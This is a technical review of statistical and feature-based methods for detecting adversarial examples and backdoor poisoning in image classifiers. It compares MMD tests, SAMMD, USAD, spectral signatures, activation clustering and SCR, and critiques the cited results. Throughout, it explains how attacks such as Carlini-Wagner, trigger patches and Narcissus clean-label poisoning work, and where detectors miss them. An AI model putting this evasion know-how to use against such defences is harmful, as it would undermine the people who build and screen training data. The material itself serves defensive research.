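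Some of the attacks were easy to detect. Every DREBIN feature is 0 or 1 in a real app, but the gradient and support-vector attacks produce values in between, which a defender could spot without a statistical test. The researchers also did not require altered malware to keep working, although a real attacker would. On MNIST, an ε of 0.275 is more than a quarter of the range from black to white. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that optimization-based attacks could defeat their approach. Carlini and Wagner (2017) had used such attacks against it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

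All of these batches also contained only adversarial examples, and detection became harder when the researchers mixed in clean samples. The test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, so they tried running it on a single sample, along with other simple outlier methods, but many of these could not handle high-dimensional data. They instead trained the classifier to assign adversarial examples to an extra class. They described the two-sample test as a tool for studying adversarial examples and not primarily as a defence.

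### Testing one class at a time

Handwritten digits differ so much from one another that a small alteration is hard to detect in a mixed batch. Grosse and colleagues therefore also tested each class separately, and then needed fewer samples to detect some attacks. If the model classifies altered 3s as 8s, the tester can compare them with either clean 3s (their original class) or clean 8s (their predicted class).

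The paper is inconsistent about which comparison works better. According to the text, comparing with the predicted class is generally more effective, and comparing with the original class fails completely for the decision-tree attack on MNIST. The table shows the reverse, with 50 samples being enough when comparing with the original class and 500 too few when comparing with the predicted class. The text is more plausible, since a 3 misclassified as an 8 because of one altered pixel still looks like other 3s and not like an 8.

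The discrepancy matters because a defender at test time knows only the predicted class. A buyer of training data similarly has only the supplier's label. Comparing images with clean ones from the labeled class helps detect wrong labels, but clean-label poison is correctly labeled, so only the attacker's small changes would distinguish it from the clean images.

### The same test on a car's internal network

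In *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest*, Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues (2022) used the 2017 code to protect a system that detects intrusions in a car's internal network. The system is a random forest that several vehicles train together without sharing their raw data. It sorts traffic into normal messages and three kinds of intrusion. The researchers made adversarial examples with the same four attacks and gave them to the trained forest, so this experiment did not test poisoning either.

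Testing each class of traffic separately, they usually needed 50 to 100 samples to detect the stronger gradient attacks and the support-vector attack. But how easily the test detected an attack had little to do with how much harm it did:

- The decision-tree attack cut the forest's accuracy from about 98% to 34%. The test missed it in three of the four classes and needed 500 samples in the other.
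- The gradient attack cut accuracy to about 18% both at ε = 0.29 and at ε = 0.36. The test detected only the stronger version.
- The saliency-map attack left accuracy at 97.5%, but the test detected it with 50 samples in two classes.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that data become detectable because a model misclassifies them. The test responded to how far an attack moved the features, and a small move in the right direction can do as much damage as a large one.

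Like their predecessors, Aliyu and colleagues found that mixing in normal traffic weakened the test and that the test could not identify which samples were adversarial. They proposed saving the traffic from each alarm and retraining the forest to recognize it as a new class. But in their experiments they retrained the forest on adversarial examples they had made themselves, so they already knew which samples were malicious.

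## Why the first tests failed on natural images and how they were rebuilt

Grosse and colleagues had used handwritten digits, app features and blood measurements, and most of their attacks changed the data more than necessary. Later in 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tried the MMD test on a stronger attack and on photographs, and it failed. Their experiment and the later ones that responded to it used adversarial examples given to trained models, not poisoned training data.

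### A stronger attack

Instead of shifting every pixel by a fixed amount, Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that works. Given an image x and a class t that the attacker wants the network to choose, it looks for an image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first part is the squared straight-line distance between the two images. The second, ℓ(x′), is the highest score the network gives any other class minus its score for t, and it is set to zero once t has the highest score. If c is too small, the image keeps its original classification, and if c is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of c and produces an image that the network only just classifies as t.

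In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner first confirmed that the MMD test did not flag a difference between two random sets of natural images. They then tested adversarial images, using the same estimate of MMD and the same permutation test as Grosse and colleagues. With 100 handwritten digits, the p-value stayed above 0.05, although 50 to 100 digits had been enough to detect the gradient and saliency-map attacks. On CIFAR-10, the test did not flag the adversarial images even with 10,000 of them, the size of the whole test set. The attacker did not know about the test. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

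The 10,000-image result is hard to interpret because Carlini and Wagner did not specify which natural images they compared with the altered ones. If they used the originals, each set contained a near-copy of every image in the other. The actual split would then be almost perfectly balanced, more so than most reshuffles, as with {0, 1, 2} and {0, 1, 6}, so an alarm would be less likely. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because others later reproduced the failure with random sets of 500.

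### The empty borders of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner also warned against judging a detector on MNIST alone. The digits sit in the middle of the 28 by 28 grid, so the pixels along the edge are almost always exactly 0. Typical attacks make some of these pixels slightly positive, which is easy to detect.

They discovered this while examining a detector based on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training set. On MNIST, the last 74 patterns account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance because they consist mostly of pixels from the images' empty border. Adversarial digits contained far more of these patterns than natural digits did. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, the researchers detected no difference between adversarial and natural images. Even on MNIST, an attacker might evade this detector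 by leaving the border unchanged.

An MMD test on raw pixels can benefit from the same quirk, although the warning did not concern MMD directly. Another detector, the extra-class classifier of Grosse and colleagues, showed a similar gap between the two datasets. It caught 98.5% of the stronger attack's images on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant also flagging 40% of natural images. Grosse and colleagues had never claimed that it would work on CIFAR-10.

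### Why a consistent test can miss a real difference

With a characteristic kernel, MMD is above zero whenever two distributions differ, but it may still be small compared with the differences that arise by chance between clean sets.

Suppose two bell-shaped distributions differ only in the mean of one coordinate, by one standard deviation, and every other coordinate is the same random noise in both. A tester who knew which coordinate to examine would need about 8 samples in each set for a 50% chance of an alarm at α = 0.05. A Gaussian MMD with the median bandwidth weights all coordinates equally, so it would need about 20 samples per set with 10 coordinates and about 260 with 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. With 3,072 coordinates, the squared distance between two clean samples averages 6,144, with a standard deviation of about 157. The difference in means adds only 1 to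 that average when the two samples come from different sets.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, showed that this problem is general. The power of kernel and distance tests falls polynomially as the dimension rises, provided that the extra dimensions do not also make the difference easier to detect. Many researchers had believed that these tests work well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues traced this belief partly to confusing estimating MMD with testing whether it is zero. The error of the estimate need not grow with the dimension, but MMD itself can shrink, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. In the example above, squared MMD falls from about 0.03 with 10 coordinates to about 0.0001 with 3,072.

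Five years later, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described this behaviour as largely unexplored. It also considers a related problem, testing whether two sets of measurements depend on each other. In high dimensions, one distance-based test for this has no useful power if the dependence is nonlinear and the individual measurements are uncorrelated.

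Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the sample sizes above do not carry over to real images. The same mechanism still applies, because differences between scenes can obscure the small change that an attack makes.

Grosse and colleagues could be right that adversarial data must differ from clean data, even though their test fails to detect the difference. In *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) proved a version of their argument for two-class classifiers. If an attack leaves the true labels unchanged, the error rate on adversarial examples can exceed the clean error rate by at most the L1 divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. A classifier that errs on 5% of clean images and 95% of adversarial ones therefore implies a divergence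 of at least 0.9. But the L1 divergence is very hard to estimate from a finite sample, so Zhang and colleagues use MMD in practice, and MMD can be tiny even when the L1 divergence is large.

### What Gao and colleagues blamed

Gao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2021 with six attacks, and the Gaussian MMD test failed again. They blamed three things:

- The Gaussian kernel weights all parts of the data alike, so it needs many samples to find a difference confined to one part.
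- Earlier researchers had not tuned the bandwidth for power.
- Adversarial samples may depend on one another, which breaks the exchangeability that a permutation test relies on.

The kernel and the bandwidth can explain missed attacks. Dependence cannot, because it leads to more alarms, not fewer.

To show that dependence exists, the researchers made one set of adversarial images from the classifier's training photographs and another by making four adversarial versions of each test photograph. A kernel-based measure of dependence was 13% to 14% higher than for natural images at the largest perturbation and about 1% higher at the smallest. When they compared such adversarial images with others of the same kind, an ordinary permutation test raised false alarms more than 5% of the time.

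This may not matter for a defender. If clean samples are independent, as Gao and colleagues assume, the permutation test already keeps the false-alarm rate at α. Dependence among adversarial samples affects only batches that should trigger an alarm anyway. A correction is useful when the clean data are dependent, as when a supplier takes several nearly identical photos of each scene.

### How SAMMD works

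Gao and colleagues called their new test semantic-aware MMD, or SAMMD. For each image, the tester runs a classifier trained on clean images and records the outputs of its second-to-last layer, which summarize the features the network has extracted. Natural and adversarial images differed more in the late layers than in the early ones, and the second-to-last layer also has relatively few dimensions.

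The next step is a kernel that combines these features with the raw pixels:

k(x, y) = [ (1 − β) s(x, y) + β ] · q(x, y)

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and β is a number between 0 and 1. An adversarial image and its original have almost the same pixels, so q is close to 1 and a pixel kernel alone would barely distinguish them. If their features are far apart, s is close to 0 and the combined similarity is only about β. The β term and the pixel kernel keep the whole kernel characteristic, whereas a kernel on features alone could miss differences between images that the network represents identically.

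The tester then tunes β and the two bandwidths, leaving the classifier fixed. The aim is to maximize power, which for two sets of n samples is approximately

Φ( √n · MMD² / τ − r / (√n · τ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r sets the alarm threshold, and τ measures how much the estimate of squared MMD varies by chance when the distributions differ. As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. With large sets, the best kernel is therefore the one with the highest ratio MMD²/τ. Doubling this ratio cuts the number of samples needed to about a quarter. With small sets the threshold term still matters, so the kernel with the highest ratio may not be the most powerful.

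Tuning the kernel and running the test on the same samples would cause false alarms, because some of the many possible kernels will separate any two clean sets by chance, and tuning would select them. SAMMD therefore splits both sets, tunes the kernel on one part and runs the test on the other. This avoids those false alarms but leaves fewer samples for the test.

The last step is the wild bootstrap, which replaces reshuffling. Every sample stays in its own set and receives a random weight, positive or negative. The tester recomputes squared MMD with these weights many times to see how much it varies by chance. Since the weights in each set average zero, they cancel any consistent difference between the sets. Each weight depends partly on the one before it:

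wₜ = e^(−1/l) · wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · εₜ

where εₜ is a new random draw from a standard normal distribution. Neighbouring samples get similar weights if l is large, so a run of near-copies keeps moving together, whereas reshuffling would scatter it.

Gao and colleagues tried eight values of l between 0.1 and 20, and chose 0.2 because it brought the false-alarm rate on natural images closest to 5%. At that value, the correlation between neighbouring weights is e⁻⁵, or less than 0.01, so the weights were almost independent and the procedure preserved very little of any dependence in the data. Unlike a permutation test, the wild bootstrap also guarantees the false-alarm rate only as the sets grow large.

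### How well SAMMD performed

Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on 500 natural and 500 adversarial images, then tested it on other sets, usually also of 500. Of the seven tests they compared, SAMMD had the highest power on all six attacks. Its false-alarm rate was 5.3% on photographs of house numbers and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. When they gave two pixel-based tests the same wild bootstrap, SAMMD still did better, which suggests that much of its advantage came from its features. But two kinds of features borrowed from earlier detectors led to false-alarm rates far above 5%.

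These results only partly answer Carlini and Wagner, because the attacks Gao and colleagues tested changed images much more. On one CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack moved an image by an average straight-line distance of 0.169, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues let an attack change each value by up to 8/255 in their main setting, and their smallest limit was 6/255. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image by 1.74, about ten times as far as Carlini and Wagner's attack did.

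*USAD* later reported measurements that come closer to the original attack. With a limit of 1/255, which keeps the total change to an image at or below 0.22, SAMMD's power was between 0.15 and 0.19 for batches of 50, so it would miss more than four in five of them. These figures come from different attacks and a different network, but they give little reason to think SAMMD would reliably detect the smallest changes at that batch size.

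Evidence also conflicts on whether the defender needs the same network that the attacker targeted. Gao and colleagues found that SAMMD worked well when they made the adversarial examples with one network and took the features from another, but the two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, were closely related. *USAD* tested less similar networks. Against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, SAMMD's power was 0.995 when the attack targeted the defender's own ResNet-18, but only 0.37 to 0.40 when it targeted one of three other networks.

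Gao and colleagues recommended SAMMD to anyone screening an acquired dataset, though they tested it only on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is designed to change a classifier's output, so it is likely to change the classifier's features too. But a small white square may barely change the features of a classifier that has never trained on it. A buyer would also have to tune the kernel on part of the purchased data without knowing which images, if any, were malicious.

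Zhang and colleagues tune a SAMMD kernel in advance on adversarial examples that they make themselves, then keep it fixed, so they don't have to use part of the suspect batch for tuning. If the test flags a batch, a second network removes the noise from its images, because discarding the batch would also lose any clean images in it. To do the same for poisoning, a defender would have to make realistic poison in advance, and the tuned kernel might not suit other kinds of attack.

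### Combining several kernels

Another approach is to use several kernels at once, so that the test does not depend on one good choice. Simply running a separate test with each kernel at α = 0.05 would push up the overall false-alarm rate. Researchers have developed several ways around this:

- MMDAgg runs a test with each kernel and raises an alarm if any one of them exceeds its threshold, with the thresholds adjusted to keep the overall false-alarm rate at α.
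- MMD-FUSE merges the results for all kernels into one number with a soft maximum, which the largest values dominate. It does not need to split the data.
- MMD-DUAL weights the results by how strongly they are correlated on clean data, so that two kernels that measure nearly the same thing do not count twice.

For example, suppose two kernels each give a result two standard deviations above zero. If the results are uncorrelated, MMD-DUAL's formula gives a combined score of 2² + 2² = 8. If their correlation is 0.9, the score is about 4.2, little more than the 4 that one kernel would give alone.

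### Measuring spread and response to noise

*USAD*, published in June 2026, proposes replacing MMD itself. It argues that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average position of the features, while adversarial examples also differ in how widely their features spread and how strongly they react to noise. In principle, MMD with a characteristic kernel also detects changes in spread, but it can perform poorly with small samples or, as Sejdinovic and colleagues found, in high dimensions.

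The method has two parts. The first, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the features in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, it uses two of the three averages in the formula for squared MMD: A, the average similarity within the clean set, and B, the average within the suspect batch. It leaves out the similarity between the sets:

variance discrepancy = (A − B)²

If the suspect features are more scattered than the clean ones, B is smaller than A, and variance discrepancy measures that difference directly. It does not depend on where the two sets lie, so it is zero for {0, 1, 2} and {4, 5, 6}, which are equally spread out but do not overlap.

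The second part measures how the features respond to noise. For each image, the tester makes 200 copies with slight random noise, passes them through the classifier, and computes a covariance matrix, a table of how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The tester then uses an MMD-style formula to compare the matrices from the clean set with those from the suspect batch. Adversarial examples often lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the features a lot.

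In a simulation with two-dimensional data, only variance discrepancy rose when the researchers spread the suspect points out, and only the noise measure rose when they moved the points towards the class boundary without changing their spread.

USAD combines the two parts with MMD-DUAL's weighting and sets the threshold with an ordinary permutation test, not the wild bootstrap.

### Power in small batches

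The researchers compared these tests on CIFAR-10, using batches that consisted entirely of adversarial examples. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step several times, with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value. This table shows the power of each test at α = 0.05:

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.912 |
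| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Response to noise only | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 |
| Variance discrepancy only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In 2017, the Gaussian MMD test failed to detect an attack using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, though that attack made smaller changes than the one used to test USAD. USAD detected every batch of 10 images. Variance discrepancy alone also detected every batch, so the noise measure added nothing in this experiment.

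The comparison may understate the power of the rival tests, because the researchers let MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL combine only two kernels each, to match the two parts of USAD. Some of *USAD*'s figures also disagree. For the same network, attack, limit and batch size of 50, SAMMD's power is 0.832 in one table and 0.562 in another. In a third table, the results for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE seem to be swapped. USAD still matches or beats all of these tests in each table.

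Variance discrepancy was less reliable on other networks. On WideResNet-28, a larger network, its power was only 0.321 with the same attack and limit and batches of 50. MMD-DUAL reached 0.882 and USAD 0.959, so the noise measure was essential here. On a vision transformer (a network of a different design) attacked with the fast gradient sign method, variance discrepancy never exceeded 0.811, while SAMMD reached 1.000 at every limit from 2/255 up.

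Smaller changes remained hard to detect. With a limit of 1/255 and batches of 50, USAD's power on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.219 to 0.810, depending on the attack. Its power also falls when the batch includes clean images or an attacker optimizes against the test, and harmless changes in the data can trigger it.

*USAD* suggests also using such tests to clean training data, but its experiments include no poisoned training sets. Like any test on images alone, USAD cannot detect pure label flipping. Other kinds of poison may not lie near a class boundary or change the spread of the features.

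A defender could add MMD to USAD to detect shifts that change neither spread nor response to noise. When the researchers tried this, power against the weakest attack fell from 0.769 to 0.611, because MMD added more chance variation than useful signal. Power stayed at 1.000 for attacks with limits of 3/255 or more. Someone screening training data needs the broader coverage more, because they don't know what form the poison will take, but they would need larger samples to make up the lost power.

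## The case for testing a trained model's features and scoring single samples

Gao and colleagues designed SAMMD to take its features from a classifier trained on clean images. Several backdoor defences instead train a model on the suspect data and look for poison in that model's features, one class at a time. Many of them also score each sample, because a defender who gets an alarm still has to decide which samples to remove.

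### Bringing the labels into the test

To detect flipped labels, a test has to use the labels as well as the images. One way is to add the label to each sample as an extra coordinate. In *Training Set Camouflage* (2018), an inspector uses MMD to decide whether a two-class training set looks suspicious. She sets the extra coordinate to c for one class and 0 for the other, where c is the largest distance between two samples with the same label. Samples with different labels are then at least c apart, however similar their images are.

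Suppose the clean reference set has cats at 0, 1 and 2 and dogs at 4, 5 and 6. A purchased set contains the same six numbers but labels the 4 as a cat. If the labels are ignored, the squared energy distance between the sets is 0. The label can be added as a second coordinate, 0 for dogs and 2 for cats, where 2 is the largest distance within a class of the reference set. The mislabelled sample then moves from (4, 0) to (4, 2), and the squared energy distance rises to 1/9. That is far too small to raise an alarm with six samples, but because it is not zero, a test on a large enough set with the same share of flipped labels would detect them.

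If c is tiny, the labels have almost no effect on the test. If c is huge and the bandwidth grows with it, the test detects little except a change in the numbers of cat and dog labels, so it would miss an attacker who flips equally many of each.

The tester can avoid this choice by comparing each class separately, which also concentrates the poison. If an attacker adds a trigger to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and labels them all as one class, the poison share is 1% overall but about 10% within that class. But as with running a separate test for each kernel, ten tests produce more false alarms than one, so the tester needs a stricter α for each.

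Deep k-NN applies the same idea to single samples. It flags a training image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. As Han and colleagues point out, this method depends on the labels of the whole training set. It therefore becomes less reliable as the attacker flips more labels.

### Why a trained model can amplify a trigger

A backdoor trigger such as a small white square changes few pixels, so it barely changes the distance between two photographs. But in a poisoned training set, the square predicts the label almost perfectly. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) argues that training therefore pushes a network to amplify the trigger's signal. It reports that poisoned and clean images separate in the network's learned features even when they do not separate as raw data.

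Not every measurement shows the separation. For instance, the lengths of the feature vectors for clean and backdoored images still overlapped substantially, so a detector has to find the particular direction in which the poisoned features differ.

### How far apart the features are

Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021) measured this separation directly in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*. They used CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of face photographs that they sorted into eight classes, and tried four attacks:

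- Patched: paste a small pattern onto the image.
- Blended: mix the whole image with a pattern.
- SIG: add a wave-like pattern to the image.
- Warped: bend the image slightly.

They added one malicious image for every ten clean ones, gave all the malicious images the same target label, and trained four networks on each poisoned set. In CIFAR-10, this makes about half of the images in the target class malicious.

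The researchers then compared two sets of test images, which the networks had not trained on. The network assigned all of these images to the target class, but one set was clean and the other contained the trigger. They calculated MMD, energy distance and sliced Wasserstein distance between the two sets' features at three depths of the network, using 500 images at a time. Sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto random lines, pairs the values in order along each line and averages the gaps.

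The three distances have different scales, so Xia and colleagues ranked them against two baselines. This table gives the results for a patch trigger in the deepest of the three layers of VGG-11, one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Each row shows the distance from clean images of the target class:

| Compared set | Squared MMD | Squared energy distance | Sliced Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images of the same class | 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.13 |
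| Clean images of the nearest other class | 2.47 | 622.32 | 32.67 |
| Images with the trigger | 2.88 | 606.35 | 130.11 |

(Squared MMD can exceed 2 here because the kernel combines several Gaussians.) The triggered images have the largest of the three values by MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance, so they rank 3 on both. They have the second-largest energy distance, for a rank of 2. Their average rank is 2.67.

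Xia and colleagues calculated 96 such scores, one for each combination of attack, network, dataset and depth. Of these, 95.8% exceeded 2, and 69.8% were exactly 3. Triggered images were always further from the clean target class than other clean images of that class were, so a score of 2 is not a neutral midpoint. A score above 2 means that, by at least one measure, the triggered images were further from the clean target class than a whole different class was.

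All the scores on CelebA were 3. The four scores of exactly 2 came from the deepest layer on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the network had partly merged the triggered images with the target class by that layer. Even there, squared MMD was roughly 100 to 200 times its value for two clean sets. The average score on CIFAR-10 was 2.85 in the middle layer and 2.50 in the deepest, so a defender should not look only at the deepest layer.

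These results are strong, but the comparison was easy because every image in the malicious set carried the trigger, whereas a suspect training class also contains clean images. Xia and colleagues ran no significance test, although with gaps this large, a permutation test on 500 images would almost certainly find a significant difference. They also showed that an attacker who controls the training can shrink the gaps.

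*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) uses an MMD statistic to decide which class an attacker has targeted. It treats the features of an infected class as a mixture of two subgroups and measures the distance between them. It flags a class whose statistic is far from the median for all classes, relative to how much the classes typically vary. It does not calculate a p-value, which could be misleading because if a detector has already sorted samples into suspicious and normal, the two groups will differ even in a clean class. The method needs most classes to be clean.

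### From an alarm to a list of suspects

The witness function, which shows where two distributions differ, can also rank samples. For a sample y in the suspect batch, the score is

s(y) = average of k(y, y′) over the other suspect samples y′ − average of k(y, x) over the reference samples x

A high score means y resembles other suspect samples more than clean ones. The same formula scores each reference sample, excluding the sample's similarity to itself. The average score in the suspect batch minus the average score in the reference set equals the unbiased estimate of squared MMD. The scores therefore show how much each sample contributes to an alarm.

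In a small example, the reference set is {0, 1, 2}, the suspect batch is {0, 1, 5, 6, 7}, and the kernel is Gaussian with a bandwidth of 1. The samples at 0 and 1 score −0.43 and −0.59 because they resemble the reference set. The samples at 5, 6 and 7 score 0.18, 0.30 and 0.19. If the suspect batch were {0, 1, 6}, the 6 would still rank first, but its score would be about 0 because no other sample in either set resembles it. The witness function is therefore better at finding a group of similar samples than a single outlier, which suits backdoor poisoning, where many samples share a trigger.

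The score has the same weaknesses as its kernel. If the kernel is computed on raw pixels, a small trigger would hardly change the score. The score also has no natural cut-off, since some sample ranks first even in a clean batch.

A simpler approach is to compute the distance between each single sample and the reference set. The squared MMD is then a constant minus twice the sample's average similarity to that set. Ranking samples by this distance uses only the second half of the witness function and ignores whether the samples resemble one another.

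Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, using adversarial examples rather than poisoned data. They compared a network's class probabilities for a test image with its probabilities for up to 100 clean images of the predicted class. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an adversarial image gets a larger distance than a clean one, where 50% is guessing. With single CIFAR-10 images, the AUC ranged from 71.5% for MMD against the fast gradient sign method to 94.2% for energy distance against Carlini and Wagner's attack. With 20 images at a time, it ranged from 87.4% to 95.8%.

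Those figures probably overstate performance in practice. Saha and colleagues discarded every clean test image that the network misclassified, which removed 28% of the clean test images on CIFAR-10, and these may be the clean images that look most suspicious.

The method may not carry over to poison either. Carlini and Wagner's attack produces images that the network only just misclassifies, so their class probabilities look unusual. But a network trained on backdoored images tends to give their labels very high probability. Some defences rely on this high probability, according to *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025).

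### Base rates

Scoring single samples produces many more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training images are poisoned, and a detector finds all 10 but also flags 5% of the clean ones. That is about 50 clean images, so about five in six of the flagged images are clean.

In general, if the poison share is η, the detection rate is T and the false-alarm rate is F, the fraction of flagged samples that are really poisoned is

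ηT / (ηT + (1 − η)F)

At a poison share of 1%, a perfect detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 1% just to make half of its suspects poisoned.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Deleting 50 good images from 1,000 may reduce accuracy only slightly. Checking 60 flagged images by hand to find 10 poisoned ones takes more work, and accusing the people who supplied the 50 good ones would be unfair.

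Han and colleagues tested defenses against clean-label poison by putting 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, 1% of the data. Their method, SAGE, found at least 480 of them on average in every setting, but between 35.4% and 50.8% of the images it removed were clean. This loss was modest, since SAGE removed at most 2% of the data. EPIC, an earlier method that drops samples isolated from the rest during training, removed about 20,000 images when the network was trained from scratch and found fewer than 100 of the 500. In one of these settings, both methods cut the attack's success rate to 5%, although SAGE removed 897 images and EPIC removed 20,174. Attack success alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a method identifies poison.

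### Looking for a second group

The best-known detectors for single samples use the features of a model trained on the suspect data to check whether each class contains a second group of samples. They do not use MMD or energy distance.

Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) writes the score of a sample with features h as

s = (h − h̄) · v

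where h̄ is the average for the class and v is that direction, as a vector of length 1. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores. To see why this can work, suppose poison makes up a share η of the class and is shifted by a distance d. The shift adds η(1 − η)d² to the variance in its direction. If clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction and d is 5, a 10% share raises the variance to 3.25. A 1% share raises it only to 1.25, and ordinary differences between images could easily vary more than that. The method would then rank samples by the wrong feature.

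The defender also has to decide how many samples to remove. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, so even with perfect scores, a third of the removed samples would be clean.

Activation clustering reduces the features to a few dimensions and divides each class into two clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres. K-means always produces two clusters, so the defender must decide whether either is poison. A common rule is to suspect the smaller cluster, but this rule fails if poison makes up at least half of the class.

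Xia and colleagues got excellent results from this method on one CIFAR-10 network. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the layer. But half of the test images were triggered, so the test mostly avoided the difficulty of detecting poison when it is rare.

SCAn is closer to a formal test. It separates each sample's features into a part that identifies the class and a part that varies within it, and assumes this variation follows the same distribution in every class. It then checks whether a class looks like one group or a mixture of two.

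### Removing ordinary variation first

A natural subgroup can look like poison to all three methods. The photographs labelled "dog" might split into close-ups and full-body shots, for example, and this difference could hide a smaller one caused by a trigger. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such variation in *SCR*. Their method uses 30 clean reference samples per class:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and extract the features of every sample.
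2. Approximate each suspect sample's features as closely as possible with a weighted average of the clean samples in its class. The weights are different for each sample.
3. Subtract this approximation. What remains, the residual, is the part that clean samples do not explain.
4. In each class, fit two groups to the residuals, one centred on zero and the other shifted away from it.
5. Select the classes where the shift is unusually large compared with the other classes.
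6. In those classes, flag the samples whose residuals point far enough in the direction of the shift. The clean samples set the threshold.

The researchers tested SCR on training sets poisoned with twelve backdoor attacks for CIFAR-10, and nine each for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. On average, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poison on each dataset, with false-alarm rates of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. When they gave it the original clean datasets, it flagged no classes.

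Two variations show that the direction of the residual and the selection of classes both matter. When Yang and colleagues scored samples by the size of the residual instead of its direction, detection fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100. Many samples that are unusual in the same way are more suspicious than a single unusual sample, which may be clean. The witness function relies on the same principle. When they skipped the selection of classes, the false-alarm rate rose to between 47% and 63%. They explain that the method chooses the direction to fit the suspect samples, so even clean suspects score higher along it than the reference samples do. SAMMD splits its data to avoid a similar problem.

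The low overall false-alarm rates also understate the loss of clean images in the attacked class. SCR can raise false alarms only in the classes it selects. If it selects just one class, as in Yang and colleagues' example, a rate of 1.96% over all of CIFAR-10 means it discards about a fifth of the clean images in that class. On CIFAR-100, where each class holds only 1% of the data, a rate of 0.43% means it discards about two fifths of the class's clean images. The threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 1%.

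The effect on the final model was nonetheless small. After the researchers cleaned CIFAR-10 with SCR and retrained the network, the backdoor worked on only 0.54% of triggered images. Accuracy on the attacked class was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% after removing exactly the poisoned images.

SCR has two further limits. It assumes a single target class, because it looks for one that stands out from the rest. It also needs more clean data as the number of classes grows. At 30 clean samples per class, it needs 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

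### Detection varies by attack

Yang and colleagues also ran eight other detectors, and each missed more than a fifth of the poison in at least one attack on every dataset. SCAn, for example, failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. In the other five, it found at least 90% of the poison with a false-alarm rate of 0.00%. It succeeded in all four attacks with a poison share of 5%, but in only one of the eight with a share of 1% or 2%.

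Lin and colleagues compared detectors on ten attacks and found even larger differences. This table shows their results for six of the attacks on CIFAR-10 training data with classes of equal size. Each cell gives the percentage of poison found, followed by the percentage of clean images flagged:

| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a pasted patch) | 97.8 / 2.8 | 93.1 / 5.6 |
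| Blend (a mixed-in pattern) | 96.4 / 5.7 | 91.8 / 4.9 |
| ISSBA (a different invisible trigger in each image) | 51.2 / 7.0 | 45.5 / 4.2 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 23.1 / 10.6 | 59.6 / 8.8 |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 45.6 / 17.9 | 61.3 / 5.1 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 9.3 / 26.7 | 12.1 / 8.5 |

Activation clustering found almost all of the BadNets poison but only 9.3% of the Narcissus poison. It also flagged 26.7% of the clean images in the Narcissus experiment, so it did worse than picking images at random.

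The design of Narcissus may explain this. The attacker searches for a trigger that pushes an image strongly towards the target class, and adds it only to images that already belong to that class. A network may therefore represent the poisoned images as especially typical members of the class rather than as a separate group. BadNets gives images from other classes the target label, so the network has a clear second group to represent.

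Han and colleagues got a very different result for activation clustering against Narcissus. Using it to clean CIFAR-10 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 4%. The two results are hard to reconcile, although a drop in accuracy on clean images from 95% to 90% suggests that the method also removed many clean images.

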